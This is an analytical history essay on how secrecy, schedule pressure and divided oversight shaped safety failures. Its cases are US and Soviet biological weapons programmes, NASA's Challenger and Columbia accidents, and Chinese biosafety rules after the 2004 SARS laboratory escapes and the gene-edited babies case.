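The Army also exposed people deliberately. In 1948 a Defense Department committee warned that an enemy could spread disease by sabotage, and proposed testing ventilation systems, subways and water supplies with harmless organisms. Detrick set up a Special Operations Division the following year. HistoryNet describes men secretly spraying bacteria in an airport and dropping bacteria-filled lightbulbs on New York subway tracks. It reports more than 200 such tests up to the mid-1960s.

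In September 1950 a Navy ship sprayed *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium the Army thought harmless, towards San Francisco. Over the following months a hospital in the city treated 11 patients infected with the same species, one of whom died. The doctors thought the cluster unusual enough to publish a paper on it in 1951, but they knew nothing about the spraying. After the test became public, the dead man's family sued and lost. It remains uncertain whether the test caused any of the infections, partly because nobody could investigate the possibility at the time.

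Newspapers revealed the tests in late 1976, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on them the next spring (U.S. Senate, *Biological Testing Involving Human Subjects by the Department of Defense, 1977*, 1977). The Army argued that medical experts had considered the organisms totally harmless. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson replied that such confidence often came from cases in which people had not inhaled the organism. He added that people taking antibiotics could be unusually vulnerable, and that the tests had produced very little knowledge. George Connell of the Center for Disease Control said he would never have exposed anyone to *Serratia*.

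The Army did take some precautions to protect the public. After the war it abandoned nearly all its outdoor test sites and for several years tested real pathogens only in closed chambers, partly because it did not know how to control them in the open air. It also asked for consent in Operation Whitecoat, which began in 1954 and exposed volunteer soldiers to disease under medical supervision. Health.mil's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015) says that this research led to experimental vaccines for Detrick's workers. The Army did not ask subway passengers for consent, because doing so would have revealed the test.

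### Biopreparat and the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but secretly kept and expanded its programme for decades (Medical Xpress, 2016). In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, to do weapons research alongside the military's own laboratories.

Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from two defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Alibek claimed that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees at its height. British and American inspectors visited some of its sites in 1991, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. There is therefore other evidence that the programme existed, but the staff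 total and many of the stories about laboratory accidents still rest on the defectors' testimony.

The smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, occurred in 1971, before Biopreparat existed. Ten people fell ill, and the three who had not been vaccinated died. The first patient was a young scientist who had just returned from a research voyage that passed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the military tested biological weapons. Health workers quarantined hundreds of people and vaccinated almost 50,000, which probably kept the outbreak small. The government told neither the public nor the World Health Organization, which was then trying to eradicate smallpox.

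In 2002, researchers at the Monterey Institute in California published the secret Soviet report on the outbreak. The Soviet investigators had concluded that the scientist caught the virus in one of the ports on her route. But in 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, had said that a weapons test on the island infected her. Burgasov was not a defector, but he spoke thirty years later and produced no documents. The Soviet Union had no smallpox of its own by 1971, so the virus came either from abroad or from a laboratory. The ship's route makes it plausible that a test infected her, but nobody has proved it.

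### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a microbiology facility in the city that belonged to the military rather than Biopreparat.

The KGB confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues had to reconstruct the outbreak from other evidence, which they gathered on visits in 1992 and 1993 (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). They had a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies, and the gravestones. They also interviewed survivors and relatives. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

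Investigators then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. The first human cases appeared on 4 April. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 km away.

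Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases followed the direction of the wind. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, had already reported autopsy evidence that the victims inhaled the spores. Together, the wind and autopsy evidence establish where the anthrax came from and how it spread, without relying on any defector's account.

Soviet doctors had reported 64 deaths, so the official account gave nearly the right number of deaths but the wrong cause. Alibek puts the number at 105, which he says he heard from a scientist who was there. He also says that workers removed a clogged filter, and that the next shift found no note in the logbook and started the machinery without it. This account is also second-hand, and he dates the accident to the Friday before, when the reservists were not yet at the base. Meselson and colleagues could not establish what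 caused the release.

People probably died because of the false explanation. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. The published case table gives a date of onset for 50 of the dead, of whom 44 fell ill at least five days after the release and 27 after 11 April. If Compound 19 had warned the city at once, doctors could have offered antibiotics to everyone downwind before most of the victims had symptoms. Instead, medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, which made sense if families had shared infected meat, and officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. A vaccination campaign reached about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people eligible in the worst-hit district and its surroundings, but it began only in mid-April. No one can say how many people an early warning would have saved, since anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for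 weeks and treatment would have had to last as long.

Secrecy also misled outside experts. When two Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, Meselson and several of his later co-authors found it plausible but wanted more evidence. The American agencies had been right about the source for years but could not prove it in public. Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, was quoted in May 1992 as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. According to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World Discovering*, Russia still treats the matter as an open question.

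### Why the outcomes differed

Nobody can say whether Soviet laboratory workers were less safe than American ones, because no Soviet infection counts comparable to Wedum's are public. Soviet staff did die, including Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, who was killed by the Marburg virus in 1988 after a needle accident. Any comparison of the two programmes' safety must therefore rest on how the governments treated people outside the laboratories.

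Any operator has reason to protect its staff, since trained people are hard to replace and illness interrupts the work. Wedum could act fully on that incentive because he had medical training and the power to stop work. But his methods depended on finding out who had fallen ill, and people sprayed in a city did not report to his clinic. A strong safety chief can therefore greatly improve conditions inside a secret programme while doing little for people outside it.

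The 1972 convention gave Soviet officials a further motive for lying about the 1979 deaths in Sverdlovsk, because an honest explanation would have pointed to a breach of it. The American programme was also secret, but it broke no treaty that the United States had joined, as the country had signed but not ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using biological weapons. The Army could therefore admit in 1946 that workers had been infected, though it understated the harm.

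Americans outside the programme also had more ways to challenge it when the harm was visible. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after the Army tested a nerve agent there. The Army denied responsibility at first, but farmers had the carcasses as evidence, reporters could visit the area, and Utah's senators could raise the matter in Congress. Congress restricted open-air testing of chemical and biological weapons the following year. Soviet farmers lost sheep to anthrax in 1979, but the authorities used those deaths to support their claim that contaminated meat had caused the human outbreak.

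Part of the difference was luck. American planners used organisms they believed harmless in their tests over cities. *Serratia* was less safe than they thought, but the mistake was apparently not disastrous. Compound 19 released a lethal pathogen upwind of a populated district. The United States had no accident on that scale, so its government never had to decide whether to tell residents that a leak from a secret laboratory was killing people.

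### Disclosure as delayed oversight

San Franciscans waited 26 years to learn that the Navy had sprayed their city with bacteria. Disclosure this late can't protect the people exposed, but it can lead to compensation and new rules. The clearest American example is a set of radiation experiments during and after the Second World War, in which doctors working for the atomic bomb project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. A congressional report described these and other experiments in 1986, with little effect. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome published the names and histories of some of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*, and within weeks the Energy Secretary promised to open the records.

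In January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a panel of outside experts, and told agencies to search their archives for it. By October 1995 it had gathered evidence on about 4,000 government-sponsored experiments from 1944 to 1974, as well as deliberate releases of radioactive material into the air. It found that many of the experiments had used tiny doses that probably did no harm, but some had been unethical even by the standards of their time. It also found that officials had kept some experiments secret for reasons other than national security. In a 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

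Clinton apologised when the committee reported, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium. By then nearly all the patients and many of the officials were dead. An official who approved the San Francisco test at 50 would have been 76 when newspapers revealed it, so the prospect of exposure was probably a weak deterrent. Exposure also depends on records surviving. Young used Detrick's case records to correct the Army's 1946 announcement, but at Sverdlovsk most of the surviving evidence was material the KGB had missed.

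At the 1977 hearing, Meselson had argued for preventing such abuses by not classifying the research. He cited a presidential science panel's 1970 finding that the United States did not need secret biological laboratories. The reforms that followed the radiation inquiry were narrower. In 1997 Clinton ordered agencies to tighten their rules for classified research on people by requiring informed consent, independent review and permanent records. Those rules would cover another plutonium injection, but they would not have required Compound 19 to warn its neighbours of an accidental leak, because they apply only to experiments.

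## Schedule and budget pressure at NASA

Fourteen people died in two space shuttle accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Both inquiries described a NASA safety effort that had weakened while shuttles kept returning safely. Secrecy does little to explain the deaths, since NASA launched the shuttle on live television and the engineers who distrusted its booster joints wrote memos about them for more than eight years.

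When flights succeed, safety staff look like an unnecessary expense. If the budget falls and the launch date stays the same, a manager has to cut people whose absence will not delay the next flight. Losing a technician would delay it immediately, so the cuts fall on inspectors, whose absence may even speed up the flight and causes no visible problems for years.

A run of safe flights is weak evidence of safety, just as an accident-free record was for the biodefence laboratories. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was about 79 per cent. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the orbiter on two of them.

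### Apollo 1

In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and its hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. It had also used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules without a fatal fire, which made the danger easy to discount.

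NASA also had a fixed deadline, because President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade. It stopped crewed flights for 21 months and rebuilt the capsule, but still landed on the Moon in July 1969. It had a great deal of money to do both. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside advisers that still reviews NASA's work.

In June 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, judged that NASA's safety organisation had been extensive and deliberately redundant during the Apollo years but had since become ineffective.

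### The booster joint, flight by flight

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cases that crews joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch (7 mm) thick, sealed each of these "field joints". Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings. Similar rings sealed the joint between the booster's case and its nozzle. The Presidential Commission traced the trouble with the joints to 1973, when the contractor Thiokol won the booster contract on price, although NASA's evaluators had ranked it last of four bidders on design and development.

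In 1977 Thiokol pressurised a booster case with water to about one and a half times its working pressure. The joint opened by up to 0.052 inch when it should have closed more tightly. Such an opening would loosen the seal just after ignition, when it mattered most. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that October that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. He drafted two more memos over the next fifteen months, the first of which warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either.

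Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint from one with a backup to one whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Shuttle rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would nearly always work.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What happened next |
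|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary field-joint ring by 0.053 inch | Nobody raised it at the headquarters review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch, and flights continued |
| 51-C, January 1985, joints at 53°F | Soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol named cold as a factor but accepted the risk; the headquarters review heard nothing about cold |
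| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch; its backup had lost 0.032 inch | Marshall's booster manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985, joints at 75°F | Soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints | Nobody mentioned it at the next headquarters review |
| 61-C, January 1986, joints at 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | The damage was not yet in the tracking system when Challenger launched |

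The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. The original design allowed no hot gas to touch the rings. After some rings eroded, engineers judged safety by how much a ring could lose and still seal. A ring with 0.095 inch cut away had sealed in a laboratory test, so they treated a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inch as safe, with a margin of about 5 per cent. They then added the damage from each flight to the "experience base", and similar damage on the next flight needed little discussion. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this practice to Russian roulette.

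The nozzle damage on 51-B should have discredited this reasoning, because the erosion was nearly twice the predicted maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, argued that the prediction assumed a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. He blamed a leak check run at too low a pressure to reveal the bad seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, objected that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect as well.

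The leak check was probably damaging the joints. Technicians blew air between the rings before launch to make sure they sealed, and NASA had raised the pressure so that putty could not hide a faulty ring. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them in focused jets. Damage to nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent of flights to 56 per cent after the first pressure increase and 88 per cent after the second. Engineers at both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because an undetected bad seal seemed worse. That was defensible for any single flight, but it was a poor substitute for redesigning the joint.

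A launch constraint was supposed to bar further launches until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. Mulloy, who held this authority to stop launches, was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center about the constraint, but it did not. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the problem in the tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, staff entered the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

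### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the air at the Florida launch site might be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Their bench tests suggested that a cold ring might seal too slowly. When a plate pulled away from a compressed ring at about the speed the joint opened, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with it. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the backup ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 0.17 seconds.

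The Presidential Commission reconstructed the evening from testimony. After a first call at 5.45 p.m., a deputy manager at Marshall thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested telling the programme manager at Johnson. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. On a second call, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the new data did not change the existing case for flying. According to a Thiokol executive, he also complained that under such a rule NASA could not launch until April.

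Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, could not say how much the cold would increase the risk. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a ring at 75°F. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, but stopped when they saw that nobody was persuaded. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers changed the recommendation. Lund later said that Thiokol had to prove at the meeting that the boosters were not ready, whereas every earlier review had required it to prove that they were.

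Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The officials who gave the final approval had not heard of Thiokol's objection.

The participants that night compared only the flights that had suffered damage, and these had occurred at both low and high temperatures. They could have made a better argument by including the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250 (excluding one warm flight whose boosters sank).

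That calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights was chosen after looking at the results. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the field joints' leak-check pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. But the pattern remains among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, with damage on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times. This did not prove that the joint would fail at 31°F, its estimated temperature on the day of the launch, but it was ample reason not to risk a crew at that temperature.

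### The "silent safety program"

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program" because no witness had mentioned them in hours of testimony. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference about the launch the night before, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown.

The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency and had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on these matters for the shuttle and another a tenth, together about a third of a full-time post. At Marshall, the quality director reported to the head of the directorate that developed the hardware. He admitted that the trend in O-ring damage "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data, but no one had done so. A panel on crew safety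 met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 and lapsed around 1980, because NASA had intended it only for the development years.

Safety officials caused some of the damage themselves. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson proposed that Marshall and the other centres stop reporting most problems upwards. He later explained that the old requirements were unproductive now that the shuttle was "operational", a label the programme had adopted in 1982 after four test flights. The outside panel that Congress had created after Apollo 1 examined tyres, brakes, spare parts and much else, but apparently never the details of the booster joint.

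People often quote a fall of about 70 per cent in NASA's safety, reliability and quality staff between 1970 and 1986. This figure deserves some caution because the commission's safety chapter describes reductions at Marshall and headquarters but gives no agency total. NASA's whole workforce also shrank by roughly 30 per cent over those years. If both percentages are right, the share of NASA employees in safety, reliability and quality roles fell by more than half.

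The evidence of thin staffing just before the accident is firmer. A NASA inspector told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he was the only one left of five senior inspectors who had shared the auditing work, and that the agency had only about 90 quality inspectors and planned to cut more. A NASA spokesman answered that a prime contractor now did the inspecting. This may have made up for the lost inspection hours, but it moved the checking towards the operator.

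NASA had published a goal of 24 flights a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission found that the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system and that NASA probably could not have managed the 15 planned for 1986. NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Overtime at the Kennedy Space Center reached almost 28 per cent in some departments, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the Challenger accident, tired shift workers contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another shuttle less than five minutes before its scheduled launch.

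### How the reforms decayed

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, added a third O-ring and created a headquarters safety office whose head reported to NASA's administrator. The commission also told NASA to fly only as often as its resources allowed, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* lists steps that reduced the demand for launches. The National Academies estimated that the three remaining orbiters could sustain eight to ten flights a year after a transition of about two years, well under half the old goal.

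After these reforms, many of the safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they checked, so a programme manager short of money could pay for less checking.

The shuttle programme became very short of money in the 1990s. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the shuttle budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in about a decade, and that NASA had repeatedly taken money from it to cover overruns on the space station. The shuttle workforce, mostly contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002, and the number of civil servants on the programme fell by more than half. A 1995 review had described the shuttle as a mature and reliable system and recommended handing more of the work, including safety oversight, to a contractor.

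NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, defended the cuts with arguments that had some merit. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported him as arguing that "a massive and bloated work force cannot guarantee safety", and he pointed to $1 billion spent on more reliable flight hardware. The shuttle also flew less often, seven times in 1993 and five in 2002, so the number of workers per flight fell by only about a fifth between those years. But much of the work needed to keep an ageing spacecraft safe is the same whether it flies or not. The shuttle's 87 consecutive successful flights after 1988 also made it hard to argue for more staff.

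On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to strike the orbiter, but foam had done so throughout the programme, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Foam from the same part of the tank had come loose on at least six earlier flights. On one of those flights, three months earlier, the foam hit a booster, and managers chose not to classify the event as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next launch. They were working towards a space station milestone in February 2004, and headquarters had sent some of them a screensaver that counted down the days.

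Engineers tried three times to get photographs of Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers rejected the requests or did not pursue them because nobody could show that the images were necessary. As in 1986, engineers had to show that there was a danger before they could get evidence that might have confirmed it. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The board compared the two accidents and concluded that the same organisational failures had recurred. Its main remedy was a technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every request to waive them, and determine what counted as an anomaly. The board took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear and submarine programmes. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.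 Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint if such a body had existed in 1985.

NASA tried one version of independent technical authority in 2005 and settled on another soon afterwards. Senior engineers, safety officials and doctors now hold this authority, and their funding is separate from that of the programmes they judge. They can take disagreements with a programme manager up a separate reporting chain, as far as the head of the agency. The programme manager is still responsible for schedule and cost, and the final decision on a serious dispute is still made by someone responsible for both.

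### Resources, structure or judgement

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) soon disputed the Rogers Commission's view that poor communication was the underlying problem, though it accepted that safety oversight had been grossly inadequate. It found that information about the booster joint had reached every level of shuttle management, and that headquarters had received a detailed briefing in August 1985, but nobody had proposed grounding the fleet. The committee instead blamed years of poor technical decisions. It also admitted that Congress and the White House had helped to create the pressure for an unrealistic number of flights.

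*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, similarly complains that the commission's "bad communication" thesis dominated later writing. Marshall's engineers and managers maintained that they had studied the joints and honestly judged them safe enough. Their account is believable, and it makes the case more worrying than concealment would, because it means they did not recognise the danger.

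NASA had also long distrusted numerical estimates of risk. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, who had run reliability and safety for the Apollo landings, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." That attitude made some sense when engineers were building small numbers of new machines and had few failures to count. By 1986 they had joints from 24 flights to examine, and a simple plot of the data would have helped Boisjoly more than another set of photographs.

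A shortage of money explains more about the year before the launch than about the launch decision itself, since plotting seal damage against temperature would have cost nothing and waiting for a warmer day would have cost little. Thiokol's task force on the seals had only eight to ten committed engineers, and one of its supporters opened a progress report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" NASA had planned a 27-month corrective programme while continuing to fly. More people could have finished the repair sooner, though it is doubtful that they would have finished by January 1986.

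I think NASA's organisational structure best explains why a mistaken judgement survived so long. Engineers will disagree about uncertain data, and some will be wrong. At NASA, the people responsible for launching also decided whether a doubt was serious enough to delay a launch, and the safety staff who might have objected worked for them or were absent. The House committee's evidence limits this explanation, because headquarters heard about the joint in August 1985 and still did not stop the launches.

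Investigators of the Apollo fire concentrated on bad engineering. The Rogers Commission added management and schedule pressure, and the Columbia board gave organisational causes as much weight as the technical one. The agreement between the two shuttle inquiries is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it looks, because she helped persuade the Columbia board to give organisational causes that weight, so its inquiry was not an independent test of the theory.

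### Starliner and the Artemis heat shield

In 2024 NASA had to decide whether Boeing's Starliner capsule was safe enough to bring home its first crew. Several thrusters had failed as it carried the two astronauts to the space station, and thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022. Boeing thought the capsule could bring the crew home, but NASA's engineers could not rule out further failures. In August the agency decided to return it empty and keep the astronauts on the station until February 2025, which a later delay changed to March. The head of NASA cited the Challenger and Columbia shuttle accidents when he announced the decision. Starliner landed safely, but NASA was right to require evidence that it was safe before putting the crew aboard.

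The decision to launch Boeing's Starliner with a crew looks worse in light of the investigation NASA published in February 2026, about twenty months after the launch. The investigation criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware, and NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Resources also remained under pressure. In 2025 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the space station had entered the riskiest period of its existence, partly because of a large budget shortfall, and nearly 4,000 NASA employees agreed to leave that year under a federal scheme to shrink the workforce.

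The heat shield problem on the Orion capsule, which carries crews for the Artemis Moon programme, resembles the O-ring problem on the space shuttle Challenger. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, engineers found that charred material had broken away from the shield in more than 100 places, which their models had not predicted. NASA spent about two years investigating the cause and reproduced it in ground tests. Gas had built up inside the material during re-entry and cracked it. In December 2024 the agency decided to fly the first crew with a shield of the same design and change the capsule's re-entry path, because replacing the shield would have caused another long delay.

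Unlike Thiokol in 1985, NASA had a tested explanation, and outside reviewers agreed with it. Critics, including former astronaut Charles Camarda, doubted that the agency understood the cracking well enough to predict it on a new flight path. A safe landing shows only that the margin was sufficient on one flight, so it cannot resolve that disagreement.

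## Rules that followed accidents and scandals in Chinese biotechnology

NASA made its largest safety reforms after losing crews, and Chinese biotechnology has followed a similar pattern. The state sets goals for the field in its national plans and pays for much of the work, while several ministries and local governments, down to the county, share responsibility for regulating it. Three failures tested this arrangement: the SARS virus escaped from a national laboratory in Beijing in 2004, a scientist in Shenzhen produced gene-edited children in 2018, and a state-owned vaccine plant in Lanzhou released *Brucella* bacteria in 2019. In the first two cases, the government already had a rule on the subject. The rules that followed had more legal force and heavier penalties.

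### Why binding rules come late

Local officials can show results within a year or two if they attract a famous scientist or a new vaccine plant, but if they insist on another inspection, the delay is immediate and nobody sees the accident it prevents. Most governments face this problem, but in China the ranking of legal documents adds to it. A ministry can issue guidelines quickly, but they carry only light penalties. A regulation from the State Council, the Chinese cabinet, binds every ministry and local government, and only the national legislature can create a crime. The stronger documents need agreement among more bodies, which is easier to get after a disaster.

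Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* notes that officials sometimes apply ministry guidelines unevenly, especially in regions that Beijing has given more freedom to pursue economic growth. Scientific American describes an article in which Lei Ruipeng, of a university in Wuhan, and three co-authors criticised a scientific culture that seeks quick success, and called for clear codes to replace oversight divided among ministries. *Human genome editing after the "CRISPR babies"* (Wang, Shang and Zhang, 2023) describes the reforms that followed the Shenzhen case as driven by events.

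### The SARS escapes of 2004

The SARS epidemic of 2003 infected 5,327 people in mainland China and killed nearly 350. Research on the virus expanded quickly, and 13 institutions in Beijing came to hold specimens. One was the National Institute of Virology, part of China's national disease control centre, so the state owned and ran the laboratory.

The government had acted early to control SARS research. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *传染性非典型肺炎病毒的毒种保存、使用和感染动物模型的暂行管理办法* (2003), interim measures that four agencies issued on 6 May, prohibited research on the virus without state permission. Any institution that kept or used the virus needed a level 3 laboratory and a system for reporting accidents. Workers caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore that September and in Taiwan that December. Also in December, China's health ministry again told institutions to keep their samples under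 strict control, according to China Daily's *Strict control of SARS viruses urged* (2003).

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, explain how the virus probably escaped anyway. Staff treated live virus with chemicals for 30 minutes in a level 3 laboratory, then used it as dead material in an ordinary laboratory that specialised in diarrhoea viruses. Nobody had tested whether the treatment worked or checked each batch. The measures of May 2003 required approved users to destroy the virus under official supervision once their work was finished, but had no rule on killing it for use in experiments or on checking that it was dead. Staff who believed it was dead could therefore think they were complying. The American laboratory at Dugway made the same kind of mistake with anthrax for 12 years.

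Two workers at the Beijing laboratory appear to have had SARS in early February 2004, but investigators discovered this only later, from antibodies in their blood. A postgraduate student fell ill on 25 March. She infected her mother, who died after caring for her, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Doctors treated the nurse for pneumonia and then for suspected tuberculosis. The health ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the first suspected case on 22 April, four weeks after the student fell ill and about 11 weeks after the first two workers did. In all, 11 people probably caught the virus.

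The authorities then responded very quickly, quarantining 862 people, and the outbreak ended within a month. In a statement included in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004), WHO's regional office praised contact tracing that took "a matter of hours", but said it had not received all the detailed information about the source and could not fully exclude other explanations. The health ministry's seven investigators came from the military medical academy, Beijing's disease control centre and the national centre itself, so the operator helped investigate its own accident.

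Five officials lost their jobs in July, including the national centre's director. According to Jia (2004), senior managers of a Chinese research institute had never before resigned or been dismissed over management failures. In November the State Council issued its first comprehensive regulation on laboratories that handle pathogens. It divided the laboratories into four levels, barred the lower two from experiments on the most dangerous microbes, and required the upper two to hold a certificate and get approval for such experiments. A health ministry official told China Daily that the health, agriculture and science ministries had each issued their own rules before, with no common standard (*Regulations passed to prevent virus spread*, 2004).

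### Who inspects the laboratories

*Chinese Biosafety Laws and Regulations, Including Matters of Biosecurity* (2014) describes China as close to having "an almost ideal system" of technical standards and regulations. That judgement concerns the rules more than their enforcement, which is still divided between health authorities, who supervise laboratories that work on human disease, and veterinary authorities, who supervise those that work on animals. The environment agency added its own rules for laboratories in 2006. Under the National Health Commission's *人间传染的高致病性病原微生物实验室和实验活动生物安全审批管理办法* (2006), the approval rules for work on dangerous human pathogens, national and provincial officials approve experiments, while health departments from the county level upwards supervise the laboratories in their areas.

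One gap that GAO found in the United States was that no agency was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories existed. China has closed this gap. The State Council issued its laboratory regulation, the *病原微生物实验室生物安全管理条例* (2004), after the SARS escapes. As amended in 2018, it requires the health and veterinary authorities to compile the number and location of laboratories regularly and to inform each other. The provision does not require them to inform the public. Calculating an oversight ratio like the one for American inspectors would also require the number of inspectors and their budgets in every county, and many of those inspectors probably have other duties.

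The 2018 amendments also removed the certificate that a level 3 or 4 laboratory had needed before it could work with highly dangerous microbes. Laboratories still had to get approval for the experiments. Removing the certificate may have eliminated a duplicate check, but it also gave officials fewer chances to refuse.

### Gene-edited children in Shenzhen

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a public university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third child was born later from a second pregnancy. The long-term effects of the edits are unknown, and the children did not need them, because fertility clinics could already reliably prevent a father from passing HIV to his child.

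Whether the state paid for the experiment is still disputed. China Daily's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports the provincial government's finding that He Jiankui evaded supervision and raised the money himself. But He's own documents, including a slide presentation and patient consent forms, named public funders, which Quartz's *China might have funded the Crispr baby experiment it distanced itself from* lists as the science ministry, Shenzhen's science commission and his university. The documents are weak evidence by themselves, since He also forged an ethics approval and could have named official backers to impress people.

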